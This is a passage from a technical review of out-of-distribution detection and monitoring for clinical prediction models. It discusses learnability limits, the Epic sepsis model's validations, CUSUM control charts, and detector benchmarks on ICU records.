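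Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar patients do not overlap. Suppose the training patients have potassium levels of 3.9, 4.1 and 4.2. In principle, every unfamiliar patient could have a level of exactly 4.0, and no finite sample from Boston could rule that out. Fang and colleagues proved that learning can fail in this case too, for detectors of limited flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the result to detectors without that limit. They also credit Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath with discussing in 2021 why overlapping populations defeat detection.

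Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share $\alpha$ of patients is unfamiliar, then for every learning rule there are non-overlapping populations on which its expected error is at least about $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. With 2% unfamiliar patients, that minimum is about 1.96%. A detector that never flags anybody has an error of 2%, so the largest improvement a better detector could guarantee in every case is about 0.04 percentage points.

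A detector that only ranks patients, without a threshold, faces similar limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the impossibility results to the AUROC. Stronger assumptions do make detection possible:

| What the developer can assume | Can a detector learn from familiar patients alone? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| No record could come from both populations | Not in general |
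| Unfamiliar records are at least a known distance from familiar ones | Yes |
| The populations don't overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes |
| The populations don't overlap, and familiar records are spread over a convex region, without piling up at its edge | Yes |

The three positive results are from Garov and Chaudhuri. When the distance is known, the detector accepts a new patient if her record is within that distance of at least one training record, and flags her otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar patient, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the training data grow.

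A detector may need an enormous number of training patients. Developers can know how many in advance only if familiar records lie within a region of known size, and in the convex case they can't know even then. If each of fourteen measurements is classed as low, normal or high, there are 4.8 million combinations, but the Boston data contain 21,139 stays. Measurements tend to be correlated, so real patients have only a small fraction of these combinations, but a detector is most likely to raise false alarms about patients with rare ones.

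A chest film given to an eye model probably meets the distance condition, and Fang and colleagues also conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. Patients from another hospital often don't meet the condition, because the two populations overlap. The theorems therefore allow for detecting far-OOD inputs but give much less reason to expect detection to work for the patients a hospital is more likely to see.

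### A different question from the one asked

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a broader objection. A hospital wants to know how likely it is that a patient comes from a different population. If $p$ is the distribution of familiar records, $q$ that of unfamiliar ones and $\pi$ the share of unfamiliar patients, Bayes' rule gives

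$$P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

A developer who has data only from familiar patients knows nothing about $q$, so the detector has to use a stand-in. The Mahalanobis distance and similar scores measure only how unusual a record's internal features are. Entropy and similar scores measure only how uncertain the model's predicted label is. Li and colleagues argue that both kinds of score can be wrong about both familiar and unfamiliar patients, and that tuning will not fix this.

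A network can learn to tell pneumonia from normal lungs without learning what a broken rib looks like. A film with a broken rib and clear lungs may therefore produce the same internal features as a normal film, in which case no measure of distance between those features can detect it. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a network trained on cats, aeroplanes and trucks, whose features for dogs almost entirely overlap with those for cats. Distance measures can also flag a familiar patient as unfamiliar. If a patient with ordinary pneumonia lies at an odd angle, his features may be far from the average.

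A detector can miss unfamiliar patients even when the network has learned a feature that distinguishes them. Suppose the network has 512 independent features and unfamiliar patients differ in just one, by four standard deviations. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC above 0.99. One that used the distance over all 512 would have an AUROC of only about 0.64, because random variation in the other 511 hides most of the difference. Developers cannot know beforehand which feature to use, and Li and colleagues found that the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image worked worse for other kinds.

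Uncertainty about the label is also an unreliable sign that a patient is unfamiliar. Many patients on a ward have both pneumonia and heart failure. A model that must choose one diagnosis will split its probability between the two, so an entropy score flags these patients even if the training data included many like them. Conversely, a classifier trained only on harmless moles and melanomas may confidently call a blood blister a melanoma because it is dark and irregular, and the score then fails to flag a condition the classifier was never trained on.

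A density model estimates $p(x)$, which is only part of the formula. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example that we can read as a blood test. Familiar patients average 0 on it, unfamiliar patients average 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar patients flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC works out at 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the familiar average far below 0 flags only high values and reaches 0.92, the best possible, so making that model more accurate would make the detector worse.

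Li and colleagues extend the objection to ensembles. As the training data grow, the members' predictions differ less, even though unfamiliar patients still exist. This argument is convincing for simple models, such as the one in their demonstration, where they trained only a final linear layer. Enough data will determine that layer's slopes for all inputs. But two flexible networks could make the same predictions for every adult and different predictions for children. More data from adults would not necessarily remove this difference, so it could still warn that a child is unfamiliar.

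Their most practical point is that hospitals often want a model that keeps working rather than one that raises an alarm. Developers try to make an image model ignore differences between scanners. If they succeed, its predictions will be the same on a new scanner as on the old one, so they can't be used to detect the change. When the difference is harmless, this is a good result, and a detector that flagged every scan from the new machine would only raise needless alarms.

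### What the replies can and cannot meet

Some classifiers do become unsure far from their data. Hein and colleagues give the example of a radial basis function network, which adds up bumps centred on the training records:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

Far from every training patient, all the bumps are close to zero, so every class gets about the same probability. Hein and colleagues prove what distance is enough to guarantee this. For two classes, with $\gamma=1$ and weights that differ between the classes by 10 in total, both probabilities are between 49% and 51% for anyone more than 2.5 units from the nearest training patient.

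This answers the objection about growing confidence. Hein and colleagues described getting the same guarantee for a class of neural networks as an important open problem at the time. Ulmer and Cinà list distance-aware networks among the approaches to pursue. The lung-cancer system described earlier uses a similar idea, since its internal features preserve distances between images.

Distance awareness does not help with a patient who is unfamiliar but close to the training data, or with populations that overlap. It also depends on a good distance measure, so irrelevant features remain a problem. A probability of 50% would not distinguish a completely unfamiliar patient from an ordinary close call.

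Developers can also train with outliers. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images, made from shuffled or random pixels, and penalised the network for being confident about them. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the one that made the network most confident, and trained on that. This version lowered confidence on noise and on many unrelated real images, while keeping a similar error rate on the original task. This answers the overconfidence objection for images, where the theorem on ReLU networks does not directly apply.

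But random noise looks nothing like a child's chest film, and outlier training teaches a network only about the outliers it is shown. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that outlier training also failed to fix density models for certain data sets. Li and colleagues tried adding an "other" class, which worked only for test images similar to the training examples of "other". They also found that a network trained to be unsure about outliers became less accurate on altered versions of familiar images. A hospital that trained its model this way might therefore get its warnings but also worse predictions after a change of scanner.

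The impossibility theorems describe the worst case, but a hospital does not face every possible population and can list many of the shifts it expects, such as children, implants, new scanners and data errors. Fang and colleagues themselves recommend different algorithms for different scenarios instead of one that works everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data are easier than the worst case.

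A list of expected shifts partly addresses the impossibility theorems, because the detector no longer has to handle unfamiliar patients hidden at a potassium level of exactly 4.0. It can also address Li and colleagues' objection. With examples of children's films, a developer can estimate $q$ as well as $p$ and train a classifier to separate the two, although overlap between them still limits its accuracy. Li and colleagues accept that this works if the examples are representative of the cases the hospital will receive.

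The more foreseeable a shift is, though, the less a hospital may need a statistical detector. A child's age is in the record, so a simple rule could block the model for anyone under 18 with almost no errors. A trained detector is more useful for foreseeable problems that nobody records reliably, such as an implant missing from the notes or an electrode in the wrong place. Nobody can supply examples of a new disease beforehand, and there the objections of Fang, Li and their colleagues mostly still apply.

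## The case for local testing and continuous monitoring

A hospital may be able to detect a change across many patients even if its detector can't reliably flag a single unfamiliar one. Suppose a new scanner raises every patient's unfamiliarity score by half a standard deviation. A patient from the new scanner then scores higher than one from the old scanner only 64% of the time, too weak a difference to flag individuals. But the average over 100 patients varies only a tenth as much as a single score, so the same shift moves it by five of its own standard deviations. Such averaging helps explain how Olsson and colleagues could detect a change of scanner from only 49 biopsies.

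Supporters of local testing and monitoring want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before relying on it, and to keep checking it afterwards. They point out that a model can fail on ordinary patients, whom no detector would flag.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example is Epic Systems' sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals installed. Epic's medical record software covers 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic based the first version of the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

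*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709). About one in eight hospitalizations with an alert involved sepsis. Wong and colleagues also looked at patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, since an alert could have helped them most. The model identified 183 of them, or one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

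Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise.

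A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults suggests another reason. When the researchers used scores from a patient's whole stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. With only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62%, close to the 2021 result. With only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, it was 53%, barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the model was partly picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered. An OOD detector would probably not have exposed this problem, because the records could resemble the training data even when the model's warnings came too late.

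The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. Its first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals that found the model did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

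Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
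|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites. It also lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. But staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours.

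The difference in thresholds is perhaps the strongest argument here for local testing. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would miss many more if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. A hospital can't learn this from an AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Testing each model locally and repeatedly

In 2023 Youssef and colleagues argued that recurring local validation, meaning repeated tests of this kind at each hospital, should replace the usual external validation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, an editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study had already warned that a model that succeeds in one setting or period may not suit another. The editorial also said that health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate such models.

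Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a local test at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. They trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 of the group's own encounters. They then ran it for 24 weeks, scoring adult patients every 15 minutes without showing clinicians the scores.

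On 198,494 encounters, the model's AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis most common in research, 0.94 under one based on US hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under one for public health surveillance. The model's predictions were the same in all three cases. A hospital therefore has to decide what counts as sepsis before it can say how good its model is, and it has to keep to that definition to compare results from year to year.

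### How a control chart works

Even a yearly test could leave a fault in place for months. Manufacturers have long used control charts to detect when a production process drifts, and a hospital can apply the same method to a model's inputs or outputs. Using one common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, takes four steps.

1. Choose a statistic that is available every day, such as the average unfamiliarity score or the share of patients with no lactate result.
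2. Set limits from a baseline period in which the model worked well. The hospital calculates the mean $\mu_0$ of the daily values and their standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Accumulate the deviations. Starting from zero, add each day's value $x_i$ to a running sum, after subtracting the baseline mean and a small allowance $k$, often $\sigma/2$, for ordinary variation:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-\mu_0-k)$$

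4. Raise an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit $h$, often $4\sigma$. A second sum does the same for downward shifts.

Suppose the average unfamiliarity score in a ward has a baseline mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4. The allowance is then 2 and the limit is 16, so each day adds its value minus 52. A new scanner arrives on day 4:

| Day | Average score | Average minus 52 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
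| 1 | 51 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 53 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 48 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 57 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 54 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 58 | 6 | 13 |
| 7 | 56 | 4 | 17 (alarm) |

A simpler chart, which raises an alarm only when one day's value is more than three standard deviations from the mean, would not have raised one here, because every value lies within those limits, 38 and 62. If daily averages follow a bell curve, the simpler chart takes about 15 days on average to detect a rise of six points, and the CUSUM chart takes about five.

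With these settings, the CUSUM chart raises a false alarm about once every 168 days, so a hospital that charts 20 unrelated measurements would get one about every eight days. Raising the limit to $5\sigma$ lengthens each chart's interval between false alarms to about 465 days but delays a true alarm by roughly one day. Real wards also vary more than this calculation assumes. For instance, a chart with a July baseline could raise an alarm every winter when flu patients arrive.

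### Control charts for radiology images

Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the FDA, tried both kinds of chart on medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. They simulated a clinic that handles 100 images a day for 60 days, and scored each image by how closely its features in a neural network matched the average features of the familiar images.

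In one simulation, Zamzmi and colleagues used CT slices across the body as the familiar images and lengthwise slices as the unfamiliar ones. Halfway through, they raised the share of lengthwise slices from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two to four days later, depending on the allowance, and gave no false alarms. The simpler chart flagged only day 37 and then returned to normal, so users might have dismissed the flag as a fluke. When the researchers added other kinds of scan to a stream of chest X-rays, the CUSUM chart took one or two days to raise an alarm.

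When applied to single images, the CT score flagged 98% of the lengthwise slices but also 15% of the proper ones. On a day with four lengthwise slices among 100, that means about four correct flags and 15 false ones. A radiographer might soon ignore such a detector, but tracking the same score across the whole stream of images revealed the change within days.

The chart's success depended on the features used to compute the score. For the CT slices, Zamzmi and colleagues took these from a network they had trained on labelled examples of both kinds of slice, so they had anticipated the shift. An autoencoder trained without such labels caught only 1.4% of the lengthwise slices. If the score hardly differs between familiar and unfamiliar images, adding it up over many days will not help much.

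The most realistic simulation added children's chest films to a stream of adult ones. The CUSUM chart quickly detected the change but also raised several false alarms before it. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest this happened because some of the children were teenagers whose films look adult. That could explain why the score would miss some children, but it hardly explains alarms raised when nearly all the films came from adults.

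This kind of alarm also shows only that the inputs have changed. Ulmer and colleagues found that such changes do not necessarily make predictions worse. A hospital has to compare the model's predictions with outcomes to learn whether they have become worse.

### Why outcomes are hard to monitor

Outcomes often arrive late. A hospital that tracks deaths within 30 days has to wait a month before it can judge today's predictions, and then needs data on enough deaths to tell a real change from chance.

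A useful alert also changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If the alerts lead doctors to treat all 100, and treatment prevents 20 of the 40 cases, only 20 flagged patients deteriorate. The share of correct alerts appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, although the model is as accurate as before. Retraining the model on these records would teach it to underestimate how likely such patients are to deteriorate without treatment.

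Sepsis labels can cause the opposite error, making a model look better than it is. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt both orders, so a patient can meet part of the sepsis definition because the model flagged her. If everyone overlooks a patient's sepsis, including the model, she isn't counted as a missed case.

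Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but are somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new version went live. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four health systems had already used alerts from the first version, which could have affected the historical rates.

A silent test like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids the problem because staff don't see the alerts and so can't react to them. Silent testing is much harder once staff depend on the alerts, which is why the four health systems in the 2026 study could not run both versions silently. Hiding the alerts for a random share of patients would also give clean labels, but few hospitals would want to do that for sepsis.

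### Estimating errors before deployment

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, try to estimate how often a model will err at a new hospital before anyone there uses it. The new hospital supplies patient records but no outcomes. The original hospital has outcomes for only some of its patients. For instance, doctors order a troponin test, which detects heart damage, only when they think it worthwhile, so nobody knows what the untested patients' results would have been.

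Again, $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of records at the original and the new hospital. For each patient at the original hospital, $\ell$ is the size of the model's error, $d$ is 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise, and $\pi(x)$ is the chance that a patient with record $x$ had it. The expected error at the new hospital is then

$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{d}{\pi(x)}\cdot \ell\right]$$

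If patients over 80 are twice as common at the new hospital as at the original one, and doctors at the original hospital tested only a quarter of them, each tested patient over 80 counts eight times. The factor of two is the same weight that adapts conformal prediction to a new hospital, and the factor of four corrects for the missing tests.

Such large weights make the estimate unstable, because a few patients can dominate it. Ulichney and Coston therefore train a second model to predict the size of the error from a patient's record. They average its predictions over the new hospital's patients and use the weights only to correct its mistakes. The remaining bias depends on the second model's errors multiplied by the errors in the weights, so it is small if both are fairly accurate.

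They tested the method on eICU data by training a model at one hospital and applying it to three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. Their estimate had less bias at all three hospitals than plain weighting or methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. However, one of the simpler methods matched its overall error at two of the hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

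They then used real laboratory results. For high levels of BNP, a marker of heart strain, the new method estimated a much higher error at two of the three other hospitals than the original hospital's figures suggested. A hospital that relied on the original figures might have been too optimistic, but the true error is unknown because many patients never had the test.

The method also assumes that the recorded features explain which patients doctors chose to test. In the experiment with real results, those features were demographics, admission details and the type of intensive care unit. Doctors order a troponin test because a patient has chest pain or looks unwell, but those features include neither. Ulichney and Coston found in simulations that all the methods became more biased as the effect of such an unrecorded factor grew. Like weighted conformal prediction, their method requires patients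 with the same recorded features to have the same risk at both hospitals.

### What monitoring can miss

Monitoring detects a change only after it has affected some patients. In the CT simulation, with a four-day delay, the model would process about 400 images before the alarm, roughly 16 of them unsuitable for it. A warning on each unsuitable image, if it were reliable, could have protected the first of those patients. The delay would be much longer if monitoring relied on outcomes that take a month to arrive.

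An average can also hide poor performance in one group. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The model can fairly easily rank them below the patients with sepsis, which raises the overall AUROC to 0.89. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. A hospital could chart each group separately, but each chart would then cover fewer patients, and the hospital would have more false alarms to investigate.

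Small hospitals have too few cases to detect a decline in a model's performance quickly, even without dividing patients into subgroups. Suppose a model that used to catch 60% of sepsis cases now catches 40%. A simple statistical test at the 5% significance level needs about 37 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Mass General Brigham's two academic centres each had about 70 cases a week under the research definition, so each would reach 37 in about four days. Its two smallest hospitals each had about two a week and would need four months. Under the public health definition, which counts fewer cases, the two smallest hospitals would need more than a year.

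The manufacturer could pool data from many small hospitals, and the FDA already encourages companies to monitor their devices. But pooled figures would average over the differences between hospitals, which are the reason for testing locally.

Local testing also takes skilled staff. The team at Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to the hospitals' own records, write database queries for three definitions of sepsis, and check a sample of patient records. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues.

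Published tests don't necessarily change what hospitals use, either. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its model. More than 100 organizations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

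## Do detectors recognise patients from other groups and hospitals?

Researchers can test a detector directly by training it on one group of patients and giving it records from another. Most such tests on hospital records date from 2020 to 2023, before the newest methods, but studies from 2025 and 2026 have repeated or extended the earlier tests.

### Groups left out of training

Ulmer and colleagues ran one of the first of these tests in 2020, on the Boston and eICU records they had used to predict deaths. Medical professionals helped them choose groups that might be new to a model when it is used on a ward. The groups were men, women, white patients, Black patients, planned admissions, emergency admissions, and people with one of four diagnoses: acute kidney failure, epilepsy, thyroid disorders, or high blood pressure with complications. In the Boston data they added newborns. They left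 out each group in turn, trained every model on the remaining patients, and checked whether the excluded group got higher uncertainty scores.

Eight of the ten models predicted death. They included logistic regression, ordinary neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout and three kinds of ensemble. The other two, the Gaussian density model and the autoencoder, did not use the outcome. In both databases, all ten models failed to recognise any group other than the newborns.

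Here are some of the Boston groups. The third column gives the share of the 588 features whose average in the group differed significantly from the average in the other patients.

| Group left out | Size relative to the training set | Features that differ | AUROC for predicting death in the group, most neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 15% | 70% | 0.34–0.36 |
| Planned admissions | 13% | 64% | 0.88 |
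| Emergency admissions | 87% | 59% | 0.74 |
| Acute kidney failure | 20% | 57% | 0.78 |
| Black patients | 10% | 51% | 0.85 |
| Men | 55% | 30% | 0.85 |

An AUROC of 0.35 means that the networks usually gave newborns who died a lower risk than newborns who survived. A warning was badly needed for newborns, though a simple rule about age would have provided one. The detectors gave no useful warning about emergency admissions, where the networks' predictions were also weak. Failing to flag planned admissions did no harm, because the networks predicted deaths in that group better than usual.

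Some of the poor performance on emergency patients may come from the small training set rather than from anything unusual about those patients. Emergency patients make up 87% of the data, so without them the networks had only about 2,000 planned admissions to learn from.

### Why only the newborns stood out

In the eICU data, the detectors missed planned admissions even though 81% of the features differed. This counts against the idea that a detector only needs enough features to differ. The Boston data suggested that idea, because newborns had the largest share of differing features there.

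A significance test only shows that two averages differ, and with thousands of patients even a tiny difference can be significant. With roughly 2,000 planned admissions in Boston and 12,800 other patients, a gap of about 0.06 standard deviations would be significant in the test Ulmer and colleagues used. When the gap in a feature is that small, a planned admission has a higher value than another patient only 52% of the time.

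When Ulmer and colleagues plotted the eICU patients, the planned admissions were scattered among the other patients. Newborns differ from adults much more than planned admissions differ from other patients. A heart rate of 140 is normal in a newborn but alarming in a resting adult, and a newborn's normal blood pressure would be dangerously low in an adult. The researchers had also limited their main cohort to adults, so the training data contained no patients similar to newborns.

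They suggest another reason counting features is a poor guide. A model relies on some features more than others, so a large difference in a feature it hardly uses may have little effect on its uncertainty.

### Why many scores fell below chance

Ulmer and colleagues also tested the models on simulated data errors by multiplying one feature by up to 10,000, and repeated the test with 100 different features. A useful uncertainty score should rise with the size of the error. For most of the models that predicted death, the AUROC for detecting the errors instead fell far below 0.5, so the corrupted record usually got a more confident prediction than the original.

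This fits the theory that a network's confidence tends to grow on inputs far from the training data. Averaging several networks did little to help, but the Gaussian model and the autoencoder did not have this problem.

Two of the predictive models also avoided it. One was an ensemble that ties each network to its own random starting point, which makes the networks more varied, so their predictions differ more on unusual records. The other was a network with a probability distribution over each weight, but its AUROC for predicting death was only about 0.62. Ulmer and colleagues think that it appeared cautious because it had learned too little.

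Below-chance scores on real patients probably have a simpler cause, which is that some groups have a low risk of death. The highest class probability here depends only on the predicted risk, so the model makes confident predictions for these groups even if it was not trained on such patients. Patients admitted for planned surgery are usually at low risk, and the predictive models were especially bad at recognising planned admissions.

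Finally, Ulmer and colleagues trained models on each database and tested whether they flagged patients from the other as unfamiliar. The Gaussian model and the autoencoder did best in both directions. The two unusual predictive models did fairly well when trained on Boston and tested on eICU, but not the other way round, so their success may have depended on quirks of the Boston data. A detector that correctly rejected patients from the other database would also have discarded good predictions, since most of the networks had a mortality AUROC of about 0.87 on them.

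### COVID-19 patients in Amsterdam

A year later, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues reported much better results in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021). They advised against using a predictive model's own uncertainty and tested six density-based methods on intensive-care records from Amsterdam. The best was a normalising flow, which learns a reversible transformation that reshapes the training records into a standard bell curve. It scores a new record by how close the record lands to the centre of that curve, corrected for how much the transformation stretched or squeezed the space around it.

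The flow detected COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 0.90, while the autoencoders and the Gaussian model scored above 0.70. The flow reached 0.97 to 0.98 for patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure, and it was nearly perfect for patients still four or five days from leaving intensive care.

These groups were probably easier to recognise than those in the Boston test. The Amsterdam model was meant to predict what happens after discharge, so its familiar records came from patients on their last day in intensive care, who were well enough to leave or nearly so. Patients on blood pressure drugs or still days from discharge are sicker, and a detector can pick that up from heart rate and oxygen levels even if they are not otherwise unusual. By contrast, when Ulmer and colleagues left women out of training, the men who remained had a similar range of illness.

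It's also unclear whether the flow recognised COVID-19 itself. It scored above 0.90 for suspected cases too, some of whom presumably never had the virus. The COVID-19 records came from a separate national data collection, although the patients were from the same unit. The flow may have responded to how ill the patients were, or to how staff recorded and processed the data.

Even an AUROC of 0.90 would cause many false alarms early in an epidemic, when few patients have the new disease.

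### Another database, another ward, another age group

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) is the most thorough of the older tests on patient records. It compared seven density-based detectors with 17 post-hoc ones, using data from 54,826 patients in eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV, the newer Boston database. Because post-hoc detectors depend on the underlying network, the study tested each of them on a plain network, a ResNet (which has shortcuts between its layers) and a transformer (which weighs features against each other).

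These are the AUROCs for four of the detectors:

| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | Highest class probability, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| MIMIC-IV, heart unit | Other units | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| eICU, white | Other ethnic groups | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
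| eICU, over 70 | Younger | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| eICU | One feature × 10 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| eICU | One feature × 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.14 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues call patients from the other database far-OOD and patients from a different group within the same database near-OOD. They conclude that detecting far-OOD patients seems almost solved, while detecting near-OOD patients remains an open problem.

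The first part of that conclusion deserves some caution, because the two databases differ in more than their patients. The researchers prepared each with a different software pipeline, and the features include how often staff took each measurement. Differences in processing or recording habits could therefore separate the records even if the patients were much the same, and a perfect score of 1.00 makes such an explanation more likely than a purely medical one. The researchers also did not test the harder and more realistic case of training on some eICU hospitals and trying to detect patients from another.

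Detecting a change of database is still useful, but mostly when a hospital first installs a model. If the detector works, it flags nearly every patient on the first day. The hospital then knows it should test the model locally, but a doctor can't use the flags to identify which of her patients is unusual.

The near-OOD results are poor at any threshold. To catch 95% of patients from other ethnic groups, the autoencoder would have to flag about 93% of white patients. A shift in sex was no easier to detect, with AUROCs close to 0.5 in both databases. A change of ward was the easiest of these shifts to detect, but with an AUROC of 0.79, the detector would still catch fewer than half of the unfamiliar patients if it flagged 10% of familiar ones.

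Some of these failures may be harmless. The benchmark hides the feature that defines the group, so a detector must identify patients over 70, for example, from measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. A patient of 69 and one of 71 may have identical readings, which no detector could tell apart. The corrupted values are a fairer test because a value ten times too high is plainly wrong, yet the best detector for that error reached only 0.84 on eICU.

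At a factor of 1,000, the best scores level off near 0.91. This may be because some features, such as the spread of a perfectly steady series of readings, can be exactly zero, and multiplying zero leaves it unchanged. If a fifth of the multiplied values were zero, even a perfect detector would score only 0.90.

Reversing the score would not reliably fix a detector with a very low AUROC. In the table, the plain network's highest class probability on MIMIC-IV has an AUROC of 0.13 for patients from the other database but 0.66 for patients from other wards. Reversing it would raise the first to 0.87 but lower the second to 0.34, and a hospital doesn't know in advance which kind of patient will arrive.

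The choice of network mattered a lot. With the transformer, the highest class probability scored 0.66 instead of 0.13 for eICU patients, and its score rose with the size of a data error instead of falling. But Azizmalayeri and colleagues found on a toy problem that the transformer was still overconfident in some directions. The transformer was also the best of the three networks at predicting death, yet the ResNet combined with a distance score often detected unfamiliar patients better. A hospital therefore can't assume that its most accurate model will also be the best basis for a detector.

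### Newer detectors for records

In *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) reran the eICU part of this benchmark with a new detector. Its network is built from adjustable curves, each taking a single feature as input. Training changes a curve only near values that occur in the training data. The detector compares the trained network with an untrained copy. If the two respond almost identically to a patient, the patient's values probably lie where there was no training data.

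Checking features one at a time would miss a patient whose values are unusual only in combination. Canevaro and colleagues therefore split the training data into clusters and train a separate network on each. A patient counts as familiar if at least one network recognises her. On a standard set of small photographs, the detector's AUROC was 0.46 without clusters and 0.94 with ten.

On eICU, the new detector scored 0.61 for ethnicity and 0.51 for age, so near-OOD detection had changed little in two years. For values multiplied by 10, 100 and 1,000, as a misplaced decimal point might do, it scored 0.65, 0.83 and 0.90. In Canevaro and colleagues' main comparison, it beat seven post-hoc detectors on these errors, but all seven used the transformer. Two older detectors had scored higher on the same test in the 2023 benchmark. The Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet reached 0.74, 0.89 and 0.91, and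 the local outlier factor, which checks whether a patient lies in a sparser region than her nearest neighbours do, reached 0.84, 0.89 and 0.91.

In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) studied real differences between hospitals using records of 44,837 patients from three Dutch intensive care units, at OLVG and Amsterdam UMC in Amsterdam and at Maasstad in Rotterdam. They trained one detector, an autoencoder, on each hospital's patients and then scored the same people with different hospitals' detectors.

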